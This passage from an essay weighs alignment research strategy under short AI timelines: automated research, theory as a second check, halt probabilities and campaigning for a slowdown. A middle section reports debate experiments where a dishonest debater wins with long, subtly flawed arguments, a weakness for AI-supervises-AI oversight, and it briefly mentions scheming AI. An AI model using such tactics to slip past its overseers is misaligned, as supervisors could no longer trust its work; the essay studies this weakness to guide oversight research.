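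Irving is acting on the same idea at a larger scale, although he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. In 2026, he and several colleagues founded Resolution, a non-profit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on automated research. They plan to use theory to decide which automated research is worth pursuing. They say a proof is worth a thousand experiments for this purpose, but admit that their own proofs will describe simplified systems and will still need testing.

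A second kind of check can greatly increase the share of accepted results that are real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are real progress. An experimental test passes all 50 and a tenth of the other 950, so only about a third of the results that pass are real. If a theoretical check is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the test's, it will remove about nine in ten of the remaining bad results, and 84% of what is left will be real. If the theory rests on the same false assumption as the experiments, the check will remove far fewer bad results.

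People can also learn from unfinished research which checks not to trust. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people, one honest and one dishonest, argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. She and her colleagues fixed several ways for the dishonest debater to win, but they couldn't fix one. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, and the honest one couldn't find the mistake, so the judge had no good reason to reject the argument.

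Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem, and that it could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise one another. If it does, an AI's failure to refute another AI's research would be weak evidence that the research is right. That is useful to know before relying on such a method, even without a solution.

Incomplete results may also be more useful in combination. Resolution's founders hope that researchers can use a theory of how networks learn to find the best time in training to intervene, and better oversight methods to decide what to change. Neither would be enough alone. They want the researchers in one organisation because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrived.

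Commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that an AI would do better with a half-finished paper than with nothing. But he guessed that short timelines still cut the value of long-term theory by a factor of about ten, because researchers could work on current systems or policy instead. He also suspected that theorists might like the argument because it justified what they were already doing. He added that giving AI systems a mistaken theory could entrench the mistake.

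Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that AI companies might never tell their AI researchers to work on a theory that the companies' leaders didn't respect. Wentworth replied that outsiders could use the companies' publicly available models. That was a reasonable answer in April 2025, but it looks weaker now. Resolution's founders expect companies to keep some of their best models from the public for significant periods, and think outside researchers may need strong security to get access. If AI progress speeds up, even a model a few months old could be far behind the best one. A small group of theorists might then have a good research programme but no suitable AI to continue it.

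Resolution's founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming. The argument for handing over unfinished theory is therefore that it could improve the odds of AI-assisted alignment succeeding. Someone who thinks that strategy has no chance needs another reason to do the research.

### A bet on having more time

Human-led research would be most valuable if dangerous AI arrived late or governments unexpectedly agreed to a long halt. Kosoy is counting partly on both. She thinks powerful AI is somewhat further away than many people worried about its risks believe. While recruiting for a 2026 fellowship, she wrote that successful governance would only give people time, and that they would still need a way to use it.

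One participant in a discussion of agent foundations thought it made more sense to hold off on the research until people knew they had time for it. Waiting would do little harm if the work could be split among many people working at once, but it does more harm if the steps have to be done in order.

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt four years from now, the halt then has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, and alignment needs 25 years of serial research.

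1. If theorists wait for the agreement, the halt has to last 25 years. The chance of that is 47%.
2. If they start now and complete the first four years of work, the halt has to last only 21 years. The chance of that is 53%.
3. Starting early therefore adds six percentage points to the chance of success if there is a halt. Since a halt has only a 10% chance of happening, it adds 0.6 points overall.

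The same people could work on AI-assisted methods instead. Suppose this would raise the chance of success by one percentage point if there were no halt, but would not change it if there were a halt.

| Chance of a halt | Gain from starting theory now | Gain from AI-assisted methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.06 points | 0.99 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

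Theory becomes the better choice once the chance of a halt is above about 14%. The exact figure isn't meaningful, but the example shows that theory can be a sensible bet even if a long halt is unlikely. It is a poor bet if the chance is tiny, or if theorists have so few ideas that four more years would bring them no closer to an answer.

Researchers can make different bets. The field has so few theorists that a handful of new researchers would probably contribute more by doing theory than by joining the hundreds who already train and adjust models. Hundreds of theorists would be much harder to justify, because most of them couldn't speed up the steps that have to be done in sequence. Funders can also spread their money across different bets. One advocate of slower research programmes argued that a grant-maker with $100 million should fund them even if it thought AGI was 80% likely to be five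 years away.

If AI arrives late, it may also be a different kind of AI. Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and spent 2025 trying to solve technical alignment using what he had learned about human social instincts, such as compassion. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he calls this work "a very important piece of the puzzle", even though many other things could go wrong. The work would probably be most valuable if he is right about language models and the next approach takes years to develop.

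### Research or campaigning?

People who could do alignment research could instead campaign for a slowdown. In 2022, before MIRI changed its strategy, one of its employees argued that research was the better use of extra effort. The employee wrote that delaying AGI by decades would definitely be very hard, whereas nobody knew how hard alignment was. A ten-year delay might be easier than alignment, but people would still have to solve alignment during it.

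The employee thought humanity had never achieved anything as politically difficult as an enforced global ban on AGI lasting 50 years or more. Regulators also had no clear test for AGI, so a ban would probably have to cover many other things. The other person in the discussion replied that work against nuclear proliferation might have prevented a nuclear war, and that a strong taboo could leave regulators with only a few isolated offenders to stop. But even this person thought MIRI should stick to research and publicly call for a moratorium, which would take little more than a blog post.

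The employee's argument depends heavily on how much time is left, because not knowing how hard alignment is gives less reason for hope as the deadline gets closer. If alignment were equally likely to need any amount of human research up to 50 years, researchers with 20 years left would have a 40% chance of finishing, while those with four years left would have an 8% chance.

The argument holds now only if two conditions are met. First, either dangerous AI is much further away than the shorter forecasts suggest, or there is a quick solution that a few more researchers would have a real chance of finding. Second, a useful delay is about as hard to get as it seemed in 2022. A delay of decades still looks very hard to get, but a delay of a year or two looks more achievable than it did then, now that Amodei and Altman both say they want to pace frontier development. Even a delay that short could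 greatly help people working on AI-assisted methods.

One weakness in the argument for campaigning is that one more campaigner may make very little difference. Irving wants a slowdown immediately, and thinks that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries, could bring one about if they all agreed. He also thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move into government, because the companies already have a lot of them and colleagues would pick up some of their work. This reasoning applies much less to theorists, because there are so few of them to pick up a colleague's work. Being good at mathematics also doesn't necessarily make someone good at lobbying.

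Some research could directly help the campaign for a slowdown. Resolution's founders decided to stay outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell". They hope to find methods that work, but if they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly. A clear demonstration that a company's oversight method fails would probably persuade more officials than another general warning that alignment is hard.
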